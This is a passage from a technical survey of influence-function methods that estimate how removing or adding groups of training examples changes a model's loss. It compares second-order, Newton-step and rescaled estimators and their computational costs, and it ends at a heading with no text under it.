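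The same formula applies to adding examples if we reverse the sign of the linear term and leave the quadratic term unchanged. A positive pair term now indicates redundancy, since adding both examples lowers the loss by less than the sum of their separate improvements. This happens with near-duplicates, although removing both raises the loss by more than the sum of the separate increases.

The pair terms in Basu and colleagues' parameter correction contribute ∇f·H⁻¹H_i H⁻¹g_j to the change in f. These contributions depend on f only through its gradient, so they vanish when that gradient is zero. Basu and colleagues explicitly separate their formula into an additive term and a pairwise one, although Heo and colleagues remark that the estimator lacks a pairwise structure analogous to their own. Unlike the pair terms of Heo and colleagues, those of Basu and colleagues are not symmetric and do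 not measure the similarity of two examples' effects.

### Linear formula, quadratic formula or direct evaluation

A third option is to calculate the new parameters θ₀ + δ and evaluate f there. The second step then adds no error, so any error comes from δ. For quadratic losses, as in the table, this gives the same result as the quadratic formula.

For other losses, the difference can be large when the parameters move far. Suppose a spam filter gives a test email even odds of being spam, so its loss is 0.69, and removing some training data raises the log-odds of the correct answer by 4. The linear formula predicts that the loss falls by 2, which would make it negative. The quadratic formula predicts no change, because its second term adds 2 back. Evaluating the loss directly gives the true fall of 0.67.

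The cost depends on how many groups we want to assess:

- The linear formula needs one solve with the Hessian for each measured loss, to get H⁻¹∇f, and then a dot product with each training gradient. The resulting scores serve for every group.
- The quadratic formula needs the parameter change itself, which takes a solve for each group, and then one product of H_f with that vector. To assess many groups, we can instead store u_i and H_f u_i for every example, but each of these is as long as the parameter vector unless we compress it.
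- Direct evaluation also needs the parameter change for each group. It then takes one pass through the model on the measured examples, with no derivatives of f. For a single group this is simpler than the quadratic formula, but every new group needs another pass, and the result does not separate into pairs.

Koh and colleagues tried evaluating the loss directly after applying the classical parameter change. This reduced the error for test loss but did not help much for self-loss, for which they recommend the Newton step instead.

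### Interaction-aware influence functions

Heo and colleagues (May 2026) build their method for groups on the quadratic formula. A complete second-order expansion of the measured loss, with the other examples' weights fixed, is

f(θ_T) − f(θ₀) ≈ ∇f·u + ∇f·H⁻¹H_T u − ½ ∇f·H⁻¹L‴[u, u] + ½ u·H_f u

The interaction-aware influence function keeps the first and last terms and drops the two middle ones, which are the previous section's corrections to the parameter change. Basu and colleagues instead keep the H_T term and treat f as linear.

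Heo and colleagues justify this choice on grounds of stability, because the measured loss is usually smooth in the parameters even where the path of retrained parameters is not. But a smooth f does not correct a poor parameter estimate. In the earlier example of a word that appears in only two emails, the classical estimate recovers 9% of the change in the word's weight. The quadratic term depends on the square of that change, so it comes out at less than 1% of its correct size.

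For logistic regression with two classes, Heo and colleagues derive a simple form for the pair term:

u_i·H_f u_j = (σ_i − y_i)(σ_j − y_j) x_i·M x_j

Here x_i is the example's list of features, y_i is its label (0 or 1), σ_i is the predicted probability of label 1, and M = H⁻¹H_f H⁻¹. The first two factors have the same sign if the labels match and opposite signs if they differ. So if two emails have similar features, as measured by M, the pair term is positive when both are spam and negative when only one is. Adding two similar spam emails is partly redundant, while adding a similar pair with different labels helps the filter tell the classes apart. The formula extends to deep classifiers if the gradient of the network's outputs replaces x_i. With more than two classes, the sign rule also depends on the predictions favouring the correct class.

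### Tests against retraining

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining on six combinations of data and model. They used logistic regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and similar networks on FashionMNIST (images of clothing) and two regression datasets. The sixth combination was ResNet-9, a convolutional network, on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Each removed group consisted of a random training example and its nearest neighbours in the model's output space, 400 examples in all, or 100 for the smallest dataset. They chose similar examples because additive estimates are known to fail on such groups. For each of 50 groups per combination, they retrained from scratch and recorded the change in average held-out loss.

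The interaction-aware estimate ranked the groups best in all six settings. Its rank correlation with retraining was up to 0.67 higher than the classical estimate's, which ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero on the harder combinations. Varying the damping from 0.005 to 0.1 hardly changed the result for the networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST. With 50 groups, a rank correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so chance cannot easily explain the largest gain.

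These tests favour the quadratic term because they use the average held-out loss, where the linear formula is likely to be weakest. They also check only the order of the groups, not the size of the predicted changes. *Groups Don't Move as One*, a follow-up from the same research group, measures both order and size on single test examples, using random groups and a linear f. It compares predictions with a substitute for retraining that penalises movement away from the original model. Correcting only the parameter change gave a median R² of 0.945 for logistic regression with 30% of the data removed and 0.975 for ResNet-9 with 1% removed, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. A linear f can therefore be accurate enough for single test examples and random groups.

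Heo and colleagues also tested the correction of Basu and colleagues. It gave unstable results when added to the classical estimate, and either made little difference or substantially lowered the correlation when added to the interaction-aware estimate. This is surprising, because a complete second-order expansion needs both corrections. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the poorly conditioned expansion of the parameters in non-convex models. An implementation that copied the sign in Theorem 1 of the original paper would also do badly, and the correlations alone are not enough to tell which was the cause.

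### Selecting training data

The second use is choosing data to add. Heo and colleagues select examples one at a time, and each candidate's score includes its pair terms with the examples already chosen. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they selected 500 or more examples from a pool of 5,000 and trained a small network on them. Selecting by the classical scores did worse than selecting at random, because the top-scoring examples in small selections came from only a few classes. With the pair terms included, the selections were about as varied as random ones and gave a lower held-out loss.

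They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 13,534 examples chosen from a pool of about 270,000. They repeated the selection for seven tasks covering mathematics, commonsense and science questions, and reading comprehension. Among the methods they compared, LESS scores examples by how similar their gradients are to those of the target task, while RDS+ and NV-Embed compare representations of the text.

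| Selection method | Average score on seven tasks | Score on GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 63.00 | 46.75 | – |
| Classical influence | 57.31 | 19.35 | 31 |
| LESS | 61.17 | 41.83 | 315 |
| RDS+ | 61.09 | 58.44 | 23 |
| NV-Embed | 61.82 | 57.97 | 109 |
| Interaction-aware influence | 66.85 | 52.69 | 31 |

The interaction-aware method had the best score on five of the seven tasks and beat random selection on all of them. It scored below both representation methods on GSM8K, and slightly below NV-Embed and LESS on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The interaction term added almost no computing time, since the one-at-a-time selection took about 50 seconds per task. Computing compressed gradients for the pool took 22 GPU-hours and preliminary fine-tuning took 9.2, but the classical method also needs both steps.

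This is good evidence that the pair terms help to avoid redundant data, but weaker evidence that the formula predicts changes in loss. The preliminary model had trained on 13,534 random examples, so the formula had to extrapolate to doubling the data. The final model was then trained from the original Llama checkpoint on the selected examples alone, which is not the change the formula describes. None of the competing methods explicitly penalises redundancy, so a simpler penalty might have worked as well. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that their selection procedure is not guaranteed to find the best subset and that errors in the approximate Hessian carry over into the estimates.

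## Taking a full Newton step, and cheaper versions of it

For quadratic losses in a convex model, a single Newton step gives the sum of the whole series of corrections to the parameter change, however slowly the series converges. But it requires solving a linear system with a different matrix for each removed set.

### The Newton step

Newton's method minimises a function by replacing it with a quadratic that has the same gradient and curvature at the current point, then moving to the minimum of that quadratic. Here the function is the loss on the retained data, L − L_T, and the current point is θ₀. The gradient of L is zero there, so the retained loss has gradient −g_T and Hessian H − H_T. Apart from a constant, the quadratic for a parameter change δ is

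−g_T·δ + ½ δ·(H − H_T)δ

Setting its gradient to zero gives the Newton step:

θ_T − θ₀ ≈ (H − H_T)⁻¹ g_T

The full Newton step differs from the classical estimate only in its matrix. The classical estimate uses H, which still includes the curvature of the removed examples, while the Newton step uses H − H_T, which excludes it. Both matrices include the regulariser's curvature.

If every loss is quadratic, the approximating quadratic is the retained loss itself, so a single step reaches θ_T however large the group is. For the ten measurements of unequal precision, the step is 2/(10 − 4) = 0.333, the same change that retraining gives. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) show algebraically that the step gives the exact refitted coefficients for least-squares regression. The retained loss must curve upward in every direction, or the formula may lead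 to a saddle point or a maximum. In a convex model, a regulariser that penalises every parameter guarantees this curvature.

Writing H − H_T as H(I − H⁻¹H_T) and expanding the inverse recovers the earlier series:

(H − H_T)⁻¹ g_T = u + H⁻¹H_T u + (H⁻¹H_T)² u + …

The first term is the classical estimate, and the second is the fixed-weight second-order correction without third derivatives. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that in linear regression the terms match the Taylor series at every order.

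In a direction where the removed group supplies a tenth of the curvature, the Newton step is 1.11 times the classical estimate and the second-order estimate is 1.10 times it, so the choice between them hardly matters. For the word that appears in only two emails, the Newton step is 11 times the classical estimate, while the second-order estimate is 1.9 times it.

### What one step misses

The Newton step treats the curvature of the retained loss as fixed at its value at θ₀. For the single-parameter spam filter that loses half its spam, it therefore predicts a change of only −0.556, while retraining gives −0.693. As the filter assigns a lower probability to spam, the curvature σ(1 − σ) falls, so the parameter moves further than the step predicts.

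The Newton step can also overshoot. Suppose we remove 60 of the 80 legitimate emails instead. The retrained filter gives even odds, a change of 1.386, but the Newton step is 12/6.4 = 1.875. This time the curvature rises as the predictions approach ½.

statsmodels' *Influence Measures for GLM Logit*, part of the documentation of a Python statistics library, warns that one-step estimates underestimate large changes. This makes sense for single observations. An observation has a large gradient when the model leans against its label. Removing it usually lets the model lean further the same way, where the curvature is lower. But as the example of the legitimate emails shows, the warning does not apply to every group.

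A second Newton step, with the gradient and Hessian recalculated at the new parameters, improves the first spam estimate from −0.556 to −0.686. Repeating the step until the parameters stop changing amounts to retraining. A check that needs less computation is to calculate the gradient of the retained loss after one step, since it would be zero at θ_T. In this example it falls from 8 to 1.3, so one step misses some of the change. Like the series estimates, the step stays finite even when all the spam is removed from the filter's training data and no retrained parameter exists.

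### From regression diagnostics to cross-validation

The Newton step began as a way to study single observations. Linear regression has an exact formula for deleting one observation, but logistic regression does not, because fitting it takes several iterations. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic regression diagnostics*, proposed starting from the fit to all the data and running just one iteration without the observation. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, note that Pregibon found the result remarkably accurate. Breheny, in lecture notes on regression, calls such approximations "usually pretty good" but warns that they may be far off for a single very influential point. They remain standard in statistical software, and Stata's manual page *logistic postestimation* lists a diagnostic called "Pregibon (1981) leverage".

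The same idea speeds up leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates a model's error on new data by predicting each example with a model trained on all the others. The exact method retrains the model n times, once for each example. Approximate leave-one-out cross-validation trains once and then takes a separate Newton step for each example. Kamiar Rahnama Rad and Arian Maleki developed a version for models with many parameters, and Wilson and colleagues proved error bounds for this kind of estimate.

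### Why groups are harder

A Newton step for a group needs a new solve for each removed set, because the matrix H − H_T depends on that set. This hardly matters in cross-validation. If each example's Hessian has low rank, as in logistic regression, we can keep the factorisation of H and solve an extra system with one row per removed example. This takes little computation for ten examples, but much more for ten thousand.

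The other drawback is that Newton steps are not additive. For the ten measurements, the Newton step predicts a change of 0.125 for removing one of the precise measurements and 0.333 for removing both. These are the true changes, and no method that adds fixed scores can reproduce them. But without stored scores to add or sort, a search through groups needs a separate Newton step for each group.

### The rescaled influence function

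Rubinstein and Hopkins propose a compromise, which is to take the Newton step for removing each example alone and add the steps up:

θ_T − θ₀ ≈ Σ_T (H − H_i)⁻¹ g_i

This is the rescaled influence function, which is additive by construction. It accounts for how removing each example changes the curvature, but not for how the removed examples affect one another.

The formula appears to need a separate matrix inverse for every training example, but in many models it reduces to multiplying by a number. In logistic regression, example i has gradient g_i = (σ_i − y_i)x_i and Hessian H_i = σ_i(1 − σ_i) x_i x_iᵀ. The matrix x_i x_iᵀ has rank one, which means that it has curvature in only one direction. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change:

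(H − H_i)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + [σ_i(1 − σ_i)/(1 − h_i)] H⁻¹x_i x_iᵀH⁻¹

h_i = σ_i(1 − σ_i) x_i·H⁻¹x_i

Now multiply by g_i. The first term gives the classical estimate H⁻¹g_i, and the second gives h_i/(1 − h_i) times the same vector. Adding them,

(H − H_i)⁻¹ g_i = H⁻¹g_i/(1 − h_i)

so each example's Newton step is its classical estimate multiplied by 1/(1 − h_i).

The number h_i is the example's leverage, the share of the model's curvature along H⁻¹x_i that the example supplies. Removing the example moves the parameters in this direction. In logistic regression, an example has high leverage if its features are unusual and the model is unsure of its label. An email full of rare words has low leverage if the filter classifies it with near certainty.

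### Why the classical estimate falls short

In a convex model, H is the sum of H_i and other matrices with no negative curvature, so h_i lies between 0 and 1. The factor 1/(1 − h_i) is therefore greater than 1 for any example that contributes curvature. For quadratic losses, the classical estimate is 1 − h_i times the true parameter change when we remove example i alone. Each precise measurement in the ten-point example has leverage 2/10 = 0.2, so the classical estimate of 0.100 is 80% of the true 0.125.

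Without a regulariser, the leverages sum to the number of parameters d, so their average over n training examples is d/n. This is negligible for a model with ten parameters and a million examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins use a spam dataset with 4,137 training emails and 3,294 word features, for which the average leverage could be as high as 0.80. A regulariser lowers the leverages by supplying some of the curvature.

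Rubinstein and Hopkins use leverage to explain why Koh and colleagues found that the classical estimate ranked groups well but was usually too small. If all the examples have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies every score by nearly the same number, which changes the size of the estimates but not their order.

Rescaling can change the order of the examples if their leverages differ. Hu and colleagues prove that even in linear regression, the classical scores can fail to rank the most influential example first, because they understate the influence of examples with high leverage. For a group, rescaling can even change the sign of the estimate. Suppose two examples have scores of 1.0 and −0.8 for some test loss, with leverages of 0.1 and 0.5. The classical scores add up to 0.2, but the rescaled scores are 1.11 and −1.60, which add up to −0.49.

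### Parallel proposals, and Newfluence

Several groups arrived at similar corrections. Huang and colleagues define an "Additive One-step Newton" estimate with the same formula as the rescaled influence function. Hu and colleagues study the linear regression version, which they call Leverage-Adjusted Greedy Selection. Rubinstein and Hopkins's 2026 paper on accuracy credits both works, along with *Rescaled Influence Functions* and Newfluence.

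Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Newfluence*, start from approximate leave-one-out cross-validation; Rahnama Rad and Maleki are among the coauthors. They derive the same factor 1/(1 − h_i) for a single removed example, but evaluate the test loss f directly at the new parameters:

f(θ₀ + H⁻¹g_i/(1 − h_i)) − f(θ₀)

The scores of different examples therefore do not simply add up, and Zou and colleagues consider only single removals.

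Their theory covers models in which the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. In these models, leverage does not shrink as the dataset grows, so the classical estimate stays too small by a factor of 1 − h_i even with unlimited data. In their simulations with weak regularisation and twice as many parameters as examples, the classical scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with retraining, compared with 0.99 or more for Newfluence. With strong regularisation, both methods ranked the examples in the same order as retraining.

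### Rescaling twice

For the ten measurements, the rescaled influence function gives 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.250, compared with 0.200 for the classical estimate and 0.333 for the Newton step. Each of the two terms subtracts the curvature of only one removed measurement, so it divides by 8 rather than by the retained curvature of 6.

This error matters most for large random groups. A random fifth of a large dataset supplies about a fifth of the curvature, so H − H_T is roughly 0.8H and the parameter change is about 1.25 times the classical estimate. Rescaling by leverage misses this, because each single example may have a leverage close to zero. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore add a factor in their 2026 paper and call the result the doubly rescaled influence function:

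θ_T − θ₀ ≈ [n/(n − k)] Σ_T H⁻¹g_i/(1 − h_i)

The new factor equals 1/(1 − p), the same as in the first-order estimate with constant total weight. In the ten-point example it is 10/8, which raises the estimate from 0.250 to 0.3125. The second-order estimate with constant total weight is also 0.3125, but the match is a coincidence.

For logistic regression with normally distributed features, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the extra factor matters for random groups with more members than the model has parameters. For the worst-case group of a given size, their bounds on the difference from the Newton step are of the same order with or without the factor.

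The extra factor can also overcorrect, because it counts each removed example's own curvature a second time. In the earlier example of ten equally precise measurements, removing the two 10s changes the average by −1.25, but the doubly rescaled estimate is −1 × (10/9) × (10/8) = −1.39. A factor of (n − 1)/(n − k) would give the exact answer here, and the difference between the two factors is negligible when n is large. The problem is more serious when a fixed regulariser supplies most of the curvature in some direction, because removing data then barely reduces the curvature there, but the formula still enlarges the estimate by n/(n − k).

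The factor depends on k, so additivity holds only among groups of the same size. Sorting still finds the group of k examples with the largest estimated effect, but the estimate for a group of 200 is larger in magnitude than the sum of the estimates for its two halves, unless that sum is zero.

### When the removed examples share a direction

A compact form of the Newton step shows what the cheaper versions leave out. For logistic regression, let X_T be the matrix whose rows are the removed examples' features, and let e be the list of their errors σ_i − y_i. Then

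(H − H_T)⁻¹ g_T = H⁻¹X_Tᵀ (I − M)⁻¹ e

M_ij = σ_i(1 − σ_i) x_i·H⁻¹x_j

where M has one row and one column for each removed example. Its diagonal entries are the leverages. The others are cross-leverages, which measure how far two examples overlap in the directions they affect. The classical estimate replaces M with zero, the rescaled influence function keeps only its diagonal, and the Newton step uses all of it.

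If two removed emails have zero cross-leverage, the rescaled estimate for the pair equals the Newton step. Rubinstein and Hopkins argue that cross-leverages are usually small when there are many parameters, because the features of unrelated examples tend to be nearly perpendicular. This is plausible for random groups, but not for near-duplicates or groups chosen because their members are alike.

In the ten-point example, all the measurements share the only direction there is, so every entry of M is 0.2 and the cross-leverages are as large as the leverages. The rescaled influence function recovers 75% of the change. For c identical examples with quadratic losses, Hu and colleagues show that removing all of them has an effect

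c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times that of removing one, where h is the leverage of each copy. An additive estimate gives only c times. With two copies and h = 0.2, the correct ratio is 2.67, which takes the 0.125 for one measurement to 0.333 for both.

Duplicates also lower each other's leverage, which makes the rescaled estimate too small when they are removed together. Ten copies of an example might have a leverage of 0.09 each, so the rescaled estimate is only 1.10 times the classical one. Together the copies supply 90% of the curvature in their direction, so the correct factor for removing all ten is 10. The same problem arises when only two emails contain a certain word and each has a leverage of 0.45. If both are removed, the rescaled influence function recovers 17% of the change in the word's weight, no better than the second-order estimate, while the Newton step recovers all of it if the curvature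 stays constant.

An additive estimate can also be too large. If removing one example moves the model's prediction for a second example towards that example's label, the second example's gradient shrinks or changes sign. Hu and colleagues construct linear regressions in which removing either of two examples raises a prediction, but removing both raises it by less than removing one alone.

### Choosing an estimator

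The table compares ways to estimate how removing a set of training examples changes a measured loss f. It lists the number of solves each method needs per new set, assuming H⁻¹∇f is already available. The two rescaled estimates also need every example's leverage, which takes either one factorisation of H or one solve per training example. This is easy for a small logistic regression, but takes a lot of computation if H is too large to factorise and each solve is iterative. Except where marked, the formulas give the parameter change, with u = H⁻¹g_T.

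| Estimator | Formula | Additive? | Solves per new set | When to choose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical influence function | u | Yes | None | All leverages are small and the group is a small share of the curvature, or only the ranking matters and leverages are similar |
| Second-order, other weights fixed | u + H⁻¹H_T u | No | One, with H | The group has a moderate share of the curvature, and a factorisation of H is available |
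| Second-order, total weight constant | [(1 − 2p)u + H⁻¹H_T u]/(1 − p)² | No | One, with H | The group is a sizeable share of the data, but less than half, and has fairly typical curvature |
| Second-order with third derivatives | u + H⁻¹H_T u − ½H⁻¹L‴[u, u] | No | One, with H | Removal changes the model's confidence noticeably |
| Interaction-aware influence function | Change in f: ∇f·u + ½u·H_f u | No | One, with H | f is near its minimum, as average held-out loss often is, and u is accurate |
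| Newton step | (H − H_T)⁻¹g_T | No | One, with the new matrix H − H_T | There are few groups to assess, or their members share a direction |
| Rescaled influence function | Σ_T H⁻¹g_i/(1 − h_i) | Yes | None | There are many small groups to assess, leverages vary, and members overlap little |
| Doubly rescaled influence function | [n/(n − k)] Σ_T H⁻¹g_i/(1 − h_i) | Among groups of the same size | None | The groups are large and close to random |
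| Newfluence | Change in f: f(θ₀ + H⁻¹g_i/(1 − h_i)) − f(θ₀) | No | One, with H | Only one example is removed and f is strongly curved |

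## Computing the estimates and what they cost

All of these estimates apply an inverse Hessian to a vector. For the logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, H has 61 million entries and takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte, so a laptop can store and factorise it. The Hessian of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million parameters, has 625 trillion entries and would take up 2.5 petabytes, so researchers usually work with Hessian-vector products instead.

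### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v:

Hv = d/ds ∇L(θ₀ + sv), at s = 0

The Hessian-vector product can be approximated by computing the gradient at two points slightly either side of θ₀ along v, then dividing the difference by the distance between the points. Automatic differentiation computes it exactly by differentiating the single number ∇L·v, as *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains with code. This exact method takes roughly four times as much arithmetic as running the model once. The result has one entry per parameter, so memory is no longer the obstacle.

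The Hessian is a sum over examples, so the Hessian-vector product Hv is too. The same code computes H_T v when run on only the removed examples and (H − H_T)v when run on the retained ones.

### Conjugate gradients

Solving Hv = g is the same as finding the v that minimises ½ v·Hv − g·v, provided that H has positive curvature in every direction. The conjugate gradient method does this using one Hessian-vector product per step:

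1. Start with v = 0. The residual r = g − Hv is then equal to g, and so is the first search direction w.
2. Compute Hw, and move v along w by the multiple (r·r)/(w·Hw), which leads to the lowest point on that line.
3. Subtract the same multiple of Hw from r to update the residual.
4. Set the next direction to the new residual plus a multiple of the old direction. The multiple is the new r·r divided by the old one, which ensures that later steps do not undo earlier ones.
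5. Repeat from step 2 until the residual is small.

Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures 10 and 1, and g = (1, 1). The solution is (0.1, 1). One step gives (0.18, 0.18), and a second gives the exact answer. With d parameters the method needs at most d steps in exact arithmetic, but it often gets close much sooner. It is slowest when the largest and smallest curvatures are far apart.

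### The second-order term

Basu and colleagues compute their correction in three steps:

1. Solve Hv₁ = g_T. This is the classical estimate.
2. Compute v₂ = H_T v₁ with a Hessian-vector product over the removed examples.
3. Solve Hv₃ = v₂.

The estimate is v₁ + v₃ if the other weights stay fixed, or [(1 − 2p)v₁ + v₃]/(1 − p)² if the total weight stays constant. For the ten measurements of unequal precision, v₁ = 0.2, v₂ = 0.8 and v₃ = 0.08.

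Most training code averages losses instead of summing them, which makes step 2 easy to get wrong. If both Hessians are averages, one over the whole dataset and one over the group, v₃ needs an extra factor of p. Without it, v₃ in this example would be 0.4.

In Basu and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the first-order estimate took 16.7 ± 2.56 seconds and the second-order estimate 28.2 ± 4.8 seconds, averaged over 100 runs for groups of up to 20% of the training data. These times would fit one conjugate gradient solve for the first-order estimate and two for the second-order estimate, at about 11.5 seconds per solve, plus about 5 seconds of other work. The paper's main text describes the extra computation as a single Hessian-vector product, but the appendix with the timings correctly includes a second conjugate gradient solve. Basu and colleagues say that the second-order method is much faster than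 retraining, but they don't give a retraining time alongside these figures.

The ratio of 1.7 applies to one group at a time. With many groups it is far larger, because the classical estimate can reuse almost all its computation across groups.

### Many groups and many test examples

One solve per measured loss f, for s = H⁻¹∇f, is enough for the classical scores of all groups, a shortcut that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also describes. The vector s replaces the solve for v₃ as well, since H is symmetric:

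∇f·v₃ = s·H_T v₁

Each new group therefore needs only the solve for v₁ and one product over its own members. The table gives the number of solves for m groups and q measured losses, assuming a linear approximation of each loss.

| Task | Classical | Second-order | Newton step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One group, one loss | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One group, q losses | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| m groups, one loss | 1 | m + 1 | m |
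| m groups, q losses | The smaller of m and q | m plus the smaller of m and q | m |

A conjugate-gradient solve of 100 steps takes 100 passes over the training data. For 1,000 groups and one loss, the classical estimate takes 100 passes, plus one to collect the training gradients. The second-order estimate takes about 100,000 passes because it needs a separate solve for each group. These solves can share passes if they run in parallel, but the amount of arithmetic stays the same and memory use grows with the number of groups. Each solve keeps four vectors in memory (v, r, w and Hw), and for a model with 7 billion parameters, each vector takes 28 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

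The Newton step never needs more solves than the second-order estimate. Its matrix differs for every group, but a solver that uses only matrix-vector products can handle this by skipping the removed examples. The solve may take more iterations, because removing curvature makes flat directions flatter. The case for the second-order estimate is therefore strongest when a stored factorisation of H makes each extra solve fast, as it does for a small logistic regression.

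We can also move the solves to the start. The classical estimate is additive, so if we store u_i = H⁻¹g_i for every training example, v₁ for any group is a sum of stored vectors. After n initial solves, a new group needs no solve at all. The product H_T v₁ still has to be computed afresh, because both H_T and v₁ depend on the group. In logistic regression it reduces to two dot products per removed example:

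s·H_T v₁ = Σ_T σ_i(1 − σ_i)(x_i·s)(x_i·v₁)

For the 55,000 MNIST images and 7,840 parameters, the stored vectors take 1.7 gigabytes. With 11 million parameters they would take 2.4 terabytes, so larger models need compression. Heo and colleagues project their language model's gradients to a lower dimension and store u_i, H_f u_i and the dot product of the two for each candidate. Choosing K examples from a pool of P then takes about K × P dot products of the compressed vectors. Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, process several queries together to compute each training gradient only once. For image-generating diffusion models, they found that storing gradients with fewer bits per number worked much better than a low-rank compression earlier researchers had used on language models.

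### Solving with small batches

Conjugate gradients needs the full dataset at every step. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) notes that estimating the Hessian from a small random batch removes the dependence on n from the cost of each step. Koh and Liang used a solver of this kind called LiSSA. With suitable scaling, each of its steps is

v ← v − η[(Ĥ + λI)v − g]

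Here Ĥ is the average Hessian on a fresh batch, λ is the damping and η is the step size. The update is stochastic gradient descent on the same quadratic that conjugate gradients minimises. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), it often needs thousands of steps to give an accurate answer.

The method can diverge if the batch is too small, even though each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the Hessian. Suppose a model has one parameter, and one example in ten has curvature 10 while the rest have zero. The average curvature is 1, so we set the step size η to 1. With one example per batch, a step leaves the error unchanged nine times in ten and multiplies it by −9 otherwise. The average error is zero, but the average squared error grows about ninefold at every step. The squared error shrinks on average only if the batch has ten or more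 examples.

Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, derive settings that avoid this. The step size should be 1/(λ_max + λ), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the average Hessian. The batch size should be at least about twice the trace (the sum of all the eigenvalues) divided by λ_max. They estimate both quantities from products with random vectors, which replaces a search over settings. With λ = 5 they recommend:

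| Model | Parameters | Minimum batch | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 100 images | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 5 images | 200 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

For ResNet-18, 150 steps use 15,000 images, about 1% of the ImageNet training set. For the language models, a single text sequence per batch is enough. Klochkov and Liu ran the method on 7-billion-parameter models using a machine with four A100 GPUs.

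The sampling error depends on the batch size, and taking more steps does not remove it. When Klochkov and Liu used batches of 10 images with ResNet-18, the scores converged more slowly than with batches of 100 or 200, even when they averaged ten runs.

For the second-order term, the product H_T v₁ should use every removed example if possible. When the removed group is small, random batches from the full dataset contain few of its members, so they estimate its curvature poorly.

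### How errors carry over

Any error e in v₁ passes through H_T into v₃, so even if the solve for v₃ is perfect, the total error in the parameter estimate is

e + H⁻¹H_T e

Suppose the solver stops at 0.18 instead of 0.20 for the ten measurements. Then v₃ is 0.072 instead of 0.080, and the estimate falls short by 0.028 instead of 0.020. In a convex model, this at most doubles the error in any direction where the group contributes part of the curvature.

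A more common problem is that the solver's error is larger than the correction. If a group supplies 2% of the curvature, its correction is about 2% of v₁, so a 5% error in v₁ would obscure it. The solver's tolerance should therefore be well below the group's share of the curvature.

Stopping the solver early mostly affects flat directions. In the two-parameter example, one step of conjugate gradients recovers only 18% of the solution in the flatter direction and overshoots in the steeper one. A small residual does not guarantee accuracy, since an error of 1 in a direction with curvature 0.01 changes the residual by only 0.01. It is safer to run the solver longer and check that the final estimate stops changing.

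Damping has a similar effect, but longer runs don't remove it. In a direction with curvature h, damping of λ multiplies the classical estimate by h/(h + λ) and the correction by the square of that factor, because the correction uses the inverse twice. With λ = 2, the classical estimate for the ten measurements falls from 0.200 to 0.167, and the correction falls from 0.080 to 0.056.

Damping reduces accuracy most where the second-order correction matters most. For the word that appears in only two emails, those emails supply curvature of 0.5 and the regulariser supplies 0.05. Damping of 0.5 lowers the share of the change that the second-order estimate recovers from 17% to 7%, and lowers the Newton step's share from 100% to 9%. In a dataset of 4,137 emails, this equals damping of only 0.0001 on the average Hessian. Basu and colleagues used 0.01 for their neural network.

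With too little damping, the inverse greatly magnifies any noise in nearly flat directions, and LiSSA needs many steps, since their number grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Repeating the calculation with half and twice the damping is a reasonable check. If v₃ changes a lot relative to v₁, the damping is determining the size of the correction. We can also interpret damping as a penalty on the distance from θ₀, in which case a damped estimate predicts the result of retraining with that penalty.

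### Negative curvature

The Hessian of a neural network often has negative eigenvalues, and both solvers can then fail. If a search direction w has negative curvature, the conjugate gradient step leads to the highest point along w instead of the lowest. LiSSA's error in such a direction grows at every step.

Damping only helps if it is larger than the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue, and Klochkov and Liu note that negative eigenvalues are not necessarily small. Damping can make the estimate worse if it nearly cancels a negative eigenvalue. For example, adding 0.01 to an eigenvalue of −0.009 leaves 0.001, so the inverse multiplies the component in that direction by 1,000.

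The Gauss–Newton matrix avoids the problem by leaving out the part of the curvature that can be negative. Let J_i be the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs for example i with respect to the parameters, and let S_i be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. Then

H = G + R, where G = Σ_i J_iᵀ S_i J_i

R contains the second derivatives of the outputs, each multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so G has no negative eigenvalues, and adding any positive damping makes it invertible. If the outputs are linear in the parameters, as in logistic regression, R is zero and G equals H. R is also close to zero if the model fits every example almost perfectly.

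The Fisher information matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix for common losses such as cross-entropy and squared error. It is the average outer product of the gradient with itself when the labels are drawn at random from the model's own predictions. The "empirical Fisher" uses the actual labels instead, and is the sum of products g_i g_iᵀ from the derivation of the second-order correction. It overstates the curvature of badly fitted examples and understates that of well-fitted ones. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer the Gauss–Newton matrix because it equals the Hessian under weaker conditions than the Fisher does.

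A second-order correction must also use the group's Gauss–Newton matrix G_T instead of H_T, so that the retained data cannot have negative curvature. This omits the group's part of R, which may be large even if R is small for the whole dataset, because examples that the model fits badly contribute most to R. The omitted part is likely to be large for a group of mislabelled images.

### The Approximate Fisher Influence Function

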